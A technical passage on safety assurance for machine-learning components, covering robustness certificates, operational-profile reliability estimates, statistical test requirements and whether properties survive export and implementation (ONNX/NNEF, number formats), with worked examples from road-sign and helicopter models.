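Diskin and colleagues separate what a tool can check from what a person has to judge. In their example, a tool can check that every hazard has an integrity level between 1 and 4, but only a review can find that an engineer has assigned level 2 to a hazard that deserves level 4. Each important item therefore has an attribute called "valid?", which a reviewer sets to true or false, and the derivation uses this value like any other fact. For the road-sign data, the formal argument would contain "valid? = true" where a GSN diagram has a goal about representativeness and a review report.

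Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, points out that a checker can be sound for a formal rule that omits part of the original requirement. Approving the rule records a decision but doesn't prove that the rule is faithful to the requirement. In Tan's trial on the design of an aircraft wing spar, an AI-generated geometry program passed all 23 automatic checks. The calculated stresses also looked favourable, but the evidence that the calculation was accurate enough fell short of a standard fixed in advance, so the workflow referred the question to an engineer instead of recording a pass.

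The two sides differ less than their rhetoric suggests. Diskin and colleagues themselves describe Workflow+ as GSN with the data flow, constraints and conformance checks made explicit, and ACCESS starts from the argument and adds much of this. The Capella extension also attaches arguments to a model of the workflow, though it leaves the conditions as text.

The remaining disagreement is about what engineers may leave out. Workflow+ requires a team to review whether its data are representative, but the team can answer "true" without giving reasons. A GSN argument can include those reasons, such as which roads the team photographed and why the missing conditions don't matter, so another expert can disagree with them. A team would benefit from using constraints for independence, versions and limits, and from requiring a written argument to support every "valid?" that safety depends on.

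## What a robustness claim says about safety in operation

All four views can make robustness a condition for implementing a model. EASA (2024) managed a two-year research project to find practical ways of complying with learning assurance, and robustness was one of its three subjects, alongside representative data and guarantees about new inputs. A team can show local robustness by designing a network whose scores can't change quickly, by verifying a finished network mathematically, or by disturbing its inputs and recording what happens. These methods support different claims, and none of them shows safety on the road without further evidence.

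### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A classifier computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest one. If F(x) is the list of scores for image x, the network is L-Lipschitz in the L2 norm when

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ for every pair of images x and x′

The Lipschitz constant L limits how much the network can amplify a change to its input. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the scores never change by more than the image does.

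This gives a guarantee for each image. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network scores a picture 0.9 for "stop" and 0.4 for "no entry", the runner-up. Its answer can change only after the gap of 0.5 has closed. The shortest way to close it is for both scores to meet at 0.65, each having moved by 0.25. The list of scores has then moved by

√(0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35

so the image must have moved by at least 0.35 too. No smaller change can alter the answer. The general formula is

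certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, points out that a single run of the model gives both scores. The certificate therefore requires almost no computation beyond the prediction itself.

L is hard to determine. For a layer that computes Wx + b, the constant is the most that the weight table W can stretch any input. A step that replaces negative numbers with zero has a constant of 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound for the whole network, but this bound is often far above the true constant. With ten layers of constant 2, the bound is 1,024 and the radius in the example shrinks from 0.35 to about 0.0003. The team can claim only this smaller radius unless it can prove a tighter bound.

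Designers therefore usually keep each layer's Lipschitz constant at 1, often by using orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. To train such layers, they can add a penalty to the training loss, compute the weights with a formula whose output always meets the constraint, or use training steps that never violate it. The penalty only brings the weights close to meeting the constraint, so a team using it has to measure the final network's Lipschitz constant before claiming a certificate.

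Brau and colleagues warn that even with a small constant L, a network's certificates will be correct but close to zero unless it is trained to separate its scores. The training loss therefore has to penalize small gaps between scores. The design also excludes ordinary attention layers, the main component of transformers, because no finite L exists for them. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older type of image model.

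### Certified results in 2026

The usual measure is certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which that classification is certified not to change under perturbations up to a stated radius. It's a better precondition than the share of robust samples in the Confiance.ai template, because that share also counts images that the model consistently misclassifies.

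Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (*LipNeXt*, 2026) trained 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. Most earlier ones had at most 32 million. The table shows some of their results alongside those of BRONet, a competing network from 2025. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet contains photographs of a thousand kinds. All radii are L2 distances.

| Dataset | Model and parameters | Radius | Correct | Correct and certified |
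|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | BRONet, 86 million | 36/255 (0.14) | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion, trained for a larger radius | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Scale clearly helped at radius 1, where the earlier model in Hu and colleagues' comparison had 51 million parameters and certified only 14.2%. The gain is less impressive at the smaller radius. They report a gain of 3 points over earlier work, but BRONet, trained with extra synthetic images, comes within half a point of LipNeXt with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

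The last two rows also show that training for the larger radius reduced the share of correct answers on undisturbed images from 57% to 41%. A road-sign reader has only a few dozen classes, so its results would probably be closer to those for CIFAR-10. Even on CIFAR-10, for almost one image in five, the best model either gives a wrong answer or can't certify its answer at a radius of 0.14.

### Checking a finished network

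A team that already has an ordinary network can give it to a formal verifier. A *complete* verifier either proves that no input within the radius changes the answer or returns an input that does. This problem is NP-complete for common networks, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly. The difficulty comes from neurons that replace negative values with zero. If 50 of them could be either active or inactive within the radius, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion.

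An *incomplete* verifier reduces computation by bounding the neurons approximately. For example, a network might take one input x between −1 and 1 and add the outputs of two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The sum is |x|, which never exceeds 1. A verifier that bounds each neuron separately calculates a maximum of 1 for each, and therefore an upper bound of 2 for the sum. If the safe limit is 1.5, it returns "unknown" although the network is safe. In a large network, such overestimates can accumulate from layer to layer.

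Randomized smoothing runs the network on many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the majority answer, so it doesn't require analyzing the network's internals. A clear majority implies a certified radius at a chosen level of confidence, and higher confidence takes more runs. The certificate applies to the voting procedure, so the car would have to run the whole vote for every image. If the engineers implement only the underlying network, the evidence does not apply to the item they implemented.

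Empirical testing works on almost any model. In the Confiance.ai procedure, Awadid and Robert also let engineers keep testing at smaller disturbances until they are almost zero, whatever the limit on lost accuracy. The resulting curve of accuracy against disturbance gives a system engineer more information than a single pass or fail result.

Methods for assessing robustness can disagree about the same image. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested four models with an attack, a sampling method for rare failures and a formal verifier in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. Two of the models classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and two classify objects from CIFAR-10. One model in each pair was adversarially trained. Distances here are in the L-infinity norm.

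| Model | Radius to check | Closest successful attack | Estimated chance of failure within the radius | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal training | 0.3 | 0.315 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | not verified |
| Digits, adversarial training | 0.3 | 0.791 | 2 × 10⁻²² | not verified |
| Objects, normal training | 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.42 | not verified |
| Objects, adversarial training | 0.1 | 0.214 | 2 × 10⁻²² | not verified |

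The normally trained object model is clearly not robust at this image. The other three might be robust but the verifier is too imprecise to prove it, or a very rare counterexample might exist. All four models fail if the precondition requires proof, but three pass if it only requires that the team found no attack within the radius. The verifier dates from 2018 and a newer one might settle some of these cases, but Dong and colleagues found that even this one took too much computation to run on all their images.

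They don't think a proof is always necessary, since every practical application accepts some risk. That is reasonable for sensor noise, but less so when someone is deliberately looking for a rare input that makes the model fail. Bouniot's lecture slides, *Robust Machine Learning* (2026), give the example of a real stop sign that models read as a 45 mph speed limit after researchers put black and white patches on it. The probability of such patches appearing by chance is a poor measure of the risk from a vandal.

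### How large a certified radius is in grey levels

The radius of 0.35 in the stop-sign example is an L2 distance, so what it allows depends on how a disturbance spreads over the picture. For the earlier image with 150,528 colour values, the certificate covers any one of these changes, given also in grey levels (a camera's 256 steps of brightness):

- a change of 0.35, or 90 grey levels, to a single colour value;
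- a change of 0.35/√300 = 0.02, or about 5 grey levels, to every value in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels;
- a change of 0.35/√150,528 = 0.0009, or about a quarter of a grey level, to every value in the image.

The last figure is the L-infinity radius that the certificate guarantees. To cover a uniform darkening by one grey level, the team would need an L2 radius of about 1.5, larger than any in the results above.

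Converting between norms like this is accepted practice. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), researchers have achieved leading certified results in L-infinity by converting L2 guarantees from randomized smoothing. The conversion is valid but assumes the worst case, so the model may tolerate far more darkening than the converted guarantee covers.

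### What a certificate leaves out

Most of what goes wrong on a road changes the image by far more than these radii. If fog raises every value in the image by 0.2, the L2 distance is 0.2 × √150,528, or about 78. A sticker of 20 by 20 pixels that changes each value by 0.5 gives a distance of about 17, roughly fifty times the certified radius of 0.35. The certificate provides no evidence about whether the model fails in these cases.

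A robust answer can still be wrong. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture. Certified robust accuracy counts only answers that are both robust and correct, but it can be calculated only for labelled test images, and the images a model receives in operation have no labels.

The certificate also can't be used to detect when the car has left its ODD, because the formula applies to every possible input. If the road-sign model scores a photograph of a cow far higher for "40 mph" than for any other class, the certificate will be large. The system needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, like the anomaly detector in SMIRK.

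Finally, robustness treats all errors alike, although some misreadings of signs are more dangerous than others. A team could set a stricter requirement for the output changes that the safety analysis identifies as dangerous.

### Weighting robustness by what the system will meet

Testers can get closer to a claim about safety by asking how often each kind of input will occur. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that testers who search for any adversarial example are likely to waste effort on inputs that almost never occur in practice. They want testers to use the operational profile, which describes how likely each input is in operation.

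In a second paper, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, turned this into an estimate of reliability, which Dong and colleagues later extended to larger images. They divide the possible inputs into m small cells and compute

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, λᵢ is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that cell, and λ is the failure rate for a random input in operation.

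Here is the same sum with three very coarse cells for the road-sign model. Suppose 90% of signs appear in clear daylight, where the model misreads 0.1%. Another 9% appear at dusk, where it misreads 1%, and 1% appear in fog, where it misreads 20%. Then

λ = 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.0038

More than half of all failures come from fog, although fog is rare. The unweighted average of the three error rates is 7%, which is much higher than the model's overall failure rate.

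The real method goes through four steps:

1. Engineers estimate how far apart inputs with different correct labels are, and make the cells smaller than that. Every input in a cell should then have the same correct label.
2. They estimate the operational profile from data, by treating regions with many data points as common ones.
3. In each cell, they sample inputs and count how often the model's answer differs from the correct label. This excludes the "dog" classifier, because stability alone earns no credit.
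4. They add up the weighted results and calculate an upper confidence bound for λ.

Dong and colleagues first applied this to points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The model had a test error of 1.8%. The average failure rate over all cells was 0.30%, but weighting by the operational profile raised it to 0.49%, because many inputs fall near the boundary where the model makes its mistakes.

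Dong and colleagues report an upper confidence bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. But if the variance in their results table is right, their formula gives a bound of almost 0.9%. The published figure would follow if the column headed "variance" actually contained standard deviations. Anyone quoting the bound in a safety case would have to find out whether the bound or the column heading is wrong.

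Images have far too many cells to examine one by one. For these, the team trains another network to compress each picture into 8 or 16 numbers and estimates the profile there. It then turns points back into images and tests a sample of small regions around them. The results for the four models in the earlier comparison are:

| Model | Test error | Estimated failure rate λ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
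| Digits, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Objects, normal training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Objects, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

The two measures rank the object models in opposite orders. The normally trained model does better on undisturbed test images but is much more likely to fail when slight noise is added. A team that looked only at test error would choose the normally trained model.

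The low figures for digits should be treated with caution. The sample contained 70,000 regions, and the whole digit dataset has 70,000 images, 60,000 of them for training. Many of the regions were therefore probably centred on images the model had been trained on. An estimate of performance in service should start from images that were not used in training.

#### Two robots

Dong and colleagues applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables and then docks. They first analysed hazards for the whole vehicle and found that a misclassified object could lead to bad navigation and then to an unsafe distance from the equipment. This links the component's failure rate to a hazard, which a certified radius alone doesn't do. But they could not set a numerical safety target because they lacked data on how well human divers or remote operators perform the same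 task.

Adversarial training lowered the vehicle's estimated failure rate. But average precision for finding the docking cage, a score that combines missed and false detections, fell from 0.91 to 0.71 on the test data. A lower overall failure rate could therefore hide a problem with docking, one of the tasks the vehicle has to do safely.

Their other case was a real wheeled robot that detects five traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered its mean average precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and the figure for the one-way sign from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues concluded that training for robustness can harm reliability. A precondition based only on robustness might have led developers to choose the less reliable model.

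#### What the estimate takes for granted

The weights are accurate only if the profile is. The method assumes that the dataset reflects how often each condition occurs in operation, but teams often deliberately collect equal numbers of examples from each class. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data or updating the profile while the system operates. Either could work for common conditions, but an event that nobody has recorded yet will still have almost no weight, however dangerous it is.

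More troubling, the engineers assume that the correct label for a cell with no labelled data is the one the model predicts most often for random inputs from that cell. If the model gives every picture in such a cell the same wrong label, that label counts as correct and the cell counts as perfect. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this fails where the model performs very badly, and propose detecting such regions or paying people to label more data. A safety assessor most needs to find those regions, so the labelling seems worth the money.

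### How much testing a low error rate takes

A team could ignore robustness and estimate the failure rate directly from tests on inputs drawn from the operational profile. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the team needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

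For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that is about 300,000 tests without a single failure.

| Failure rate to show | Tests with no failure | Tests with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million |

The model also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A model with a failure rate of exactly one in 100,000 inputs gets through 300,000 tests without a failure only 5% of the time, while a model that is ten times better passes about 74% of the time.

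A camera can record 300,000 images in under three hours, but, as with the runway images, successive frames aren't independent. If each test has to be a new encounter with a sign, and a car passes one a minute, the team needs 5,000 hours of driving. Someone also has to label every encounter correctly, because a few wrong labels would obscure an error rate this low.

Certificates don't reduce this number by much. Dong and colleagues describe their method as adding cases to the test set around each original image. A thousand certified images cover endless small variations, but they come from at most a thousand encounters, so if none of those encounters happened in fog, none of the added cases show fog.

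An error rate of 1 in 100,000 images would still produce about one error an hour, because a model running at 30 images a second processes 108,000 an hour. The car can ignore an isolated error by comparing several images, but errors often come in runs because whatever caused the first is usually still there in the next image.

### Whether monitors and careful development can close the gap

Ledinot, Quere and colleagues (2024) argue in *Perspectives on AI-ML Safety Assurance* that machine learning has a "glass ceiling" at about one error in a thousand runs of the model, while safety-critical uses need no more than one in 100,000. They argue that the usual remedies (a fault-tolerant architecture around the model, assurance of the learning process, and conventional assurance of software and hardware) would still fall short even when combined. This directly challenges the third view, which relies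 heavily on a controlled process and on the design of the surrounding system.

The ceiling is a rough figure. *A Geometric Perspective on ML Safety Assurance*, an earlier version of the argument, puts it ten times higher. Both works use a notation ("10e-3", "10e-5") that literally means rates ten times higher than those given here. The gap is about a factor of a hundred on either reading of the later paper.

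A second model might seem to close it, but two models, like the three flight computers, can fail from a common cause, such as heavy snow on a sign. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails when the first has failed)

To cut the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the second model or monitor has to catch 99% of the first model's errors. If it catches 90%, the system reaches only 1 in 10,000. SMIRK's anomaly detector reduced false detections by a factor of about 14, but it also caused more missed pedestrians. This result comes from one simulated system, so it is limited evidence, but it suggests that a factor of 100 would be hard to achieve with a monitor that sees the same image.

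The claim that no combination of measures can suffice is stronger than this arithmetic supports. A radar doesn't use the camera's picture, so its errors may overlap much less with the model's. Ledinot and colleagues have a stronger case if they mean that a good process doesn't show that the error rate is low. A model with complete records of its data and training could still make one error in a thousand, so the developer would also need 300,000 successful tests or some other evidence.

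They blame part of the problem on specifying and verifying models one example at a time. They propose also specifying and verifying whole volumes of input space, using tools from topology, statistics and control theory. This would extend an existing idea, since a local robustness proof already covers a small volume.

A team has to choose the volumes carefully, because the space of all possible images is enormous. Even a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. A region that extends 0.1 in each direction covers 0.2 of the range of each value, and therefore 0.2³⁰⁷² of the whole space, a fraction with more than two thousand zeros after the decimal point. Nearly all of that space is noise, so the team has to find the realistic images first. If eight numbers were enough to describe them, as in the compressed profile for the underwater vehicle, regions of the same width would divide the space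 into 5⁸ = 390,625 parts, which the team might be able to verify.

The team would then have to show that the eight numbers describe every image the camera could produce in service, and that each part contains only images with one correct answer. If the network that compresses the images was trained without images of fog, the team could verify all 390,625 parts without covering a foggy road. Ledinot and colleagues illustrate their method on image classification but present it as the outline of a new research field, so a developer can't yet rely on it as an established way of showing a rate of 1 in 100,000.

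## Whether a property survives export and implementation

A certified radius or a test score from the training framework probably still applies to the implemented model if its outputs differ from the trained model's by less than a millionth. But someone has to show that the difference is that small, because one misread setting during export can make it many thousands of times larger.

### Where the two models can differ

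An operator is one step of a model's computation, such as multiplying by a table of weights. Training frameworks sometimes use the same name for operators that work differently. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) gives the example of max pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small window. If the image doesn't divide evenly into windows, the framework pads the image's edges with values too low to be chosen. Keras pads only the right and bottom edges, while PyTorch pads opposite edges equally.

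Take a single row of five brightness values, 3, 8, 2, 6 and 4, and windows of two:

- Keras groups them as (3, 8), (2, 6), (4, pad) and returns 8, 6, 4.
- PyTorch groups them as (pad, 3), (8, 2), (6, 4) and returns 3, 8, 6.

Both frameworks return three values, so if an engineer moves a model from one to the other and only turns padding on, nothing crashes but the later layers receive the wrong numbers. Gauffriau and colleagues point out that a correct conversion needs a separate padding step before the pooling.

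Number formats are another source of differences. In training, many models use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. A small processor may use 16-bit numbers or integers to save memory and time. These are coarser and can also run out of range. An 8-bit integer goes from −128 to 127, so it cannot hold the result of 127 + 1. Some hardware returns 127 and some wraps around to −128.

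Even within one number format, the order of operations can change the result, because a computer rounds after every step. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A layer with a thousand inputs adds up a thousand products for each output, and a graphics processor may add them in a different order from a simple embedded processor.

The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can change the result again. It may merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. Or it may keep an intermediate result in a register with extra digits, which are lost when the program moves the number to memory.

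### What an ONNX file contains and what it leaves open

Engineers usually export a trained model to an exchange format, most often ONNX. *Compiling ONNX Neural Network Models Using MLIR* (2020) describes an ONNX file as a top-level "model" that attaches general information to a graph. The graph lists the model's inputs and outputs, its nodes, and its "initializers", which are constants such as the trained weights.

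Each node specifies an operator, its inputs, its outputs and its settings. In the road-sign model, one node might apply a convolution to "image" and "weights_1" and call the result "features_1". The next node takes "features_1" as an input, and these shared names connect the nodes. The file also gives the size and number format of the stored weights, but not the learning rate or loss function, which are used only in training.

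The file also has to record which version of the ONNX operators it uses, because their definitions change. In *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023) counted 18 versions, with 149 additions and 217 updates in total. A claim about an exported model should therefore identify the operator version as well as the file.

In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA found that ONNX's definitions of some operators lack critical details. ONNX gives the format of each number but not what should happen when a result doesn't fit. It also doesn't specify the order of additions or how to approximate functions such as the exponential. As a result, two teams could implement the same file correctly and get different outputs.

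Valot and colleagues reported in September 2025 that the SONNX working group had begun to define a safety-related profile of ONNX, which will give the operators more exact formal definitions. This should remove ambiguities like the one about padding. But if the profile defines only the mathematical meaning of each operator, the order of additions will still depend on whoever writes or generates the code.

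#### An earlier proposal based on NNEF

In 2023, Gauffriau and colleagues proposed a different format, NNEF, because its syntax and the meaning of its operators were public and almost completely defined. An NNEF description has a readable text file, with one instruction per line, and separate files for the weights. Every setting is explicit, including the padding on each edge. An engineer can compare the text line by line with the generated code, which restores some of the traceability of conventional aviation software.

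NNEF lacked a rule for when each instruction may run. Gauffriau and colleagues supplied one with Petri nets, diagrams in which a step can run once tokens mark all its inputs as ready. They then extended the format so that engineers could divide a model between components such as an ordinary processor core and a programmable chip, and proved that the divided model behaves like the original. This is useful in aviation because developers follow different standards for software and hardware. The 2023 proposal covered only feed-forward networks, in which no layer's output feeds back into an earlier layer.

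Two years later, Valot and colleagues chose ONNX, mainly because many training and deployment tools support it. That is a sensible reason, but the choice means accepting a less exact description of the model and checking more afterwards.

### How often converters change a model

Jajal and colleagues analysed 200 resolved fault reports for converters, the programs that turn PyTorch and TensorFlow models into the ONNX exchange format. In 56% of them the converter crashed, which is hard to overlook. In 33% it produced a valid file containing a model that behaved wrongly. Most of the faults (74%) occurred where the converter replaces the framework's operators with ONNX ones, which is also where a padding mistake would happen.

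Fault reports don't show how often a conversion goes wrong, so Jajal and colleagues also converted thousands of models and compared their outputs before and after.

| Models | Conversions that produced a running model | Outputs differed |
|---|---|---|
| Real models from the Hugging Face website | 2,593 | 20 (0.8%) |
| Random models generated for the test | 1,244 | 320 (26%) |

They report the figure for random models as 9% because they divide by all 3,544, most of which failed to convert or load.

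The test counts any difference of 0.0000001 or more, so some of the 320 differences may be harmless rounding. But 312 of the models that differed contained a sequence of operators that never occurred in a correctly converted model, although the individual operators were almost the same in both groups. The converters' own test suites contained hardly any of those sequences. A team with a standard network can be fairly optimistic about its conversion, but a team that combines layers in an unusual way shouldn't rely on the converter's reputation. The fault reports date from 2023 or earlier, so newer converter versions may behave better.

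### The model description and its four levels

ED-324, the unfinished aviation standard, places the model description between the two halves of the W-shaped life cycle. Implementers build from this description, which is a permanent record of the finished model, independent of the training framework. Valot and colleagues derive two objectives. The description must unambiguously define every operator and how operators combine, and the implementation must preserve the model's meaning as described. If both objectives are met, the team doesn't have to repeat its design-stage verification on the target processor.

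Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of semantics for how much the description must specify, each adding detail to the one before. The last column shows each level for a small weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃.

| Level | What the description specifies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical function, on ideal numbers | The formula itself |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result doesn't fit | 32-bit floating point, with a stated result for overflow |
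| SL2 | The order of every elementary operation, and how to approximate functions such as the exponential | (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) + w₃x₃ |
| SL3 | The registers and instructions that the hardware uses, and the rounding rule | Separate multiplications and additions, each rounded to the nearest number |

A trained model always has an SL3 behaviour, because it runs on a computer. Exporting it to ONNX discards most of the detail of that behaviour, leaving roughly SL0. The code generator and the compiler then have to supply the missing details, which may differ from those of the training framework.

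If the two models match at SL3, their outputs are identical to the last bit. Gauffriau and colleagues (2023) took this exact reproduction to be the standard's aim. To achieve it, a team may have to reverse-engineer the training framework, and repeat that work whenever the framework changes. Valot and colleagues therefore ask how large a difference the team can allow.

### Semantics preservation and error budgets

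They define an implementation as semantics-preserving if it implements the model description and still meets every requirement that the team verified on the trained model. Its outputs may differ from the trained model's as long as the verdict on each requirement stays the same.

A team could establish that a property survives export and implementation by rerunning every test on the implemented model. Valot and colleagues propose instead that the team set a limit ε on the difference between the outputs of the trained and implemented models. For each requirement, the engineers work out how much worse an error of up to ε could make the result, and they call this amount the budget. The trained model must beat the requirement by at least the budget, and the implemented model's outputs must stay within ε of the trained model's.

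The simplest requirement is that no output may be wrong by more than R. Let f(x) be the correct value for input x, f₁(x) the trained model's output and f₂(x) the implemented model's output. Then

|f(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f₁(x)| + |f₁(x) − f₂(x)|

because the total error can't be larger than the sum of its two parts. If E₁ is the trained model's largest error on the verification data, the first part is at most E₁. The requirement still holds for the implemented model if

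ε ≤ R − E₁

This is the L-infinity case, named after the norm that takes the largest difference. For R = 1.0 and E₁ = 0.55, the implementation may add up to 0.45. But if the trained model only just passes, with E₁ = 1.0, the implementation would have to match it exactly. A team that plans to use a coarse number format should therefore make it a precondition that the trained model does better than R by a margin before implementation starts.

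Other requirements need other formulas. For the mean error, the budget is ε. For classification, Valot and colleagues try different values of ε and calculate the lowest accuracy each could cause. Suppose the road-sign model classifies 9,700 of 10,000 images correctly, and in 40 of those the gap between the two highest scores is at most 0.04. An error of up to 0.02 in each score could make the model misclassify only those 40, so accuracy can't fall below 96.6%.

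For object detection, they move the corners of the predicted rectangle in the worst direction. As in the discussion of SMIRK, a rectangle that is 10% too large in both dimensions has an IoU of 0.83. If the pedestrian measures 100 by 200 pixels and the implementation moves every edge outwards by one more pixel, the IoU falls to 0.80.

The method also separates verifying the trained model from implementing it. Verifiers need labelled data and the full list of requirements, while implementers need only the model description, the trained model's outputs and ε. Implementers can compare the trained and implemented models on unlabelled inputs, which are much easier to collect. Valot and colleagues note that EASA's objective limits this check to the test dataset, which they think may not be enough.

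### A helicopter weight estimator

Valot and colleagues tried the method on an LSTM that estimates a helicopter's weight in flight. An LSTM is a type of network that carries information from one time step to the next, and this one receives 20 measurements at each of 16 steps. The verification dataset has 4,288 samples.

The designers had set limits on eight measures of error. The strictest in practice was the limit on R-squared, the share of the variation in the true values that the model accounts for. The trained model scored 0.841 against a requirement of 0.83, and Valot and colleagues used these figures to calculate an allowed error of 0.008. Their other use case, a smaller network that estimates loads on the aircraft, had an allowed error of 0.015. The table gives the largest difference from the trained model on the verification data and the published verdicts.

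| Implementation | Weight estimator (limit 0.008) | Load estimator (limit 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code, 32-bit, embedded processor | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16), server | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16), server | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
| 16-bit integers, server | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 14-bit integers, server | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
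| 12-bit integers, server | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
| 10-bit integers, server | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

BF16 does worse than FP16 because it uses fewer of its 16 bits for precision. The embedded code's errors were about ten thousand times smaller than the limit, but the code used 32-bit numbers and the engineers had switched off compiler optimization. The coarser formats ran only in a modified ONNX program on a server, so the passes for 14-bit integers and FP16 don't show that generated code in those formats would pass on the helicopter's processor.

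#### A problem with the calculated limits

Two verdicts in the last column look wrong. BF16 and 14-bit integers are marked as failing on the load estimator, although their printed errors of 0.01 are below the limit of 0.015. Rounding can't explain this, since any error that rounds to 0.01 is below 0.015.

The formula behind the limits can underestimate the worst effect on R-squared, because Valot and colleagues base it on the trained model's bias, which is its average error with positive and negative errors cancelling out. An implementation error does most harm when it goes in the same direction as the existing error on every sample. Suppose the trained model is wrong by +0.05 on one sample and −0.05 on another, so its bias is zero. If the implementation adds +0.008 to the first error and −0.008 to the second, both grow to 0.058 in size and the mean squared error rises from 0.0025 to about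 0.0034. The formula allows for a rise to only 0.0026.

The worst case depends on the mean absolute error instead:

ε² + 2ε × (mean absolute error) ≤ (R-squared achieved − R-squared required) × (variance of the true values)

With the published figures, the limit for the weight estimator drops from 0.008 to about 0.003. The embedded code still passes easily, but FP16 is too close to the limit to judge. The limit for the load estimator drops from 0.015 to about 0.0034. The two puzzling verdicts are correct under this lower limit, although the published limit doesn't explain them.

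An implementation that exceeds the limit may still meet its requirement, but this argument no longer guarantees the R-squared result. In this experiment, the team had labels for all 4,288 samples, so it could have calculated R-squared for each implementation directly. The budget is more useful when the implementers have no labels.

#### What the code generators needed

The engineers used three tools to turn the description into C code: onnx2c, ACETONE and SCADE. None of the code generators they considered could handle the ONNX operator for an LSTM, so they rebuilt the weight estimator by hand in SCADE and generated the code from that. They also had to adjust the exported ONNX files to suit the generators, which they say is always necessary.

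Each adjusted or rebuilt version is a new engineering item, and a claim about the original export doesn't automatically cover it. Valot and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the two versions are equivalent unless the tool is qualified or has enough experience in service, or someone reviews the model before and after. Comparing outputs helps because it tests the whole chain at once, though only on the inputs the team tries.

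### Carrying robustness over to the implementation

The same reasoning extends to local robustness, although Valot and colleagues don't work out a budget for it. Suppose that, for every image within the radius, each of the implemented model's scores is within ε of the trained model's. In the worst case, the implementation lowers the winning score by ε and raises a competitor's by ε. So if the trained model's winning score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε everywhere within the radius, the implemented model must choose the same class.

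The stop sign from the discussion of Lipschitz certificates had scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and a certified radius of 0.35. At distance r from that picture, the gap is at least 0.5 − √2 × r. The class is therefore safe as long as

r < (0.5 − 2ε) / √2

An error of 0.0000007 makes no visible difference to the radius, but an error of 0.02 reduces it from 0.354 to 0.325. With that larger error, an image with a gap of 0.04 or less would lose its certificate.

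Errors measured on the test data are enough to check R-squared, which describes only that data, but a robustness claim covers every image within the radius, including those nobody has tested. If 4,288 independent samples all stay within the limit, then with 95% confidence fewer than about one input in 1,400 exceeds it. Local robustness allows no exceptions, so the team needs a mathematical bound on ε within the radius.

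A robustness certificate usually covers the mathematical function in exact arithmetic, which neither the training framework nor the car uses. Comparing their outputs can therefore show close agreement even when both differ from the certified function.

### Proofs undone by rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can make a robustness proof false for the software that runs the network. They used a verifier that is supposed to settle every case, and chose images that it only just certified. They then ran the network with five implementations of the same operator and searched for nearby images that it would classify differently. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 32 of them with the fastest and least accurate implementation.

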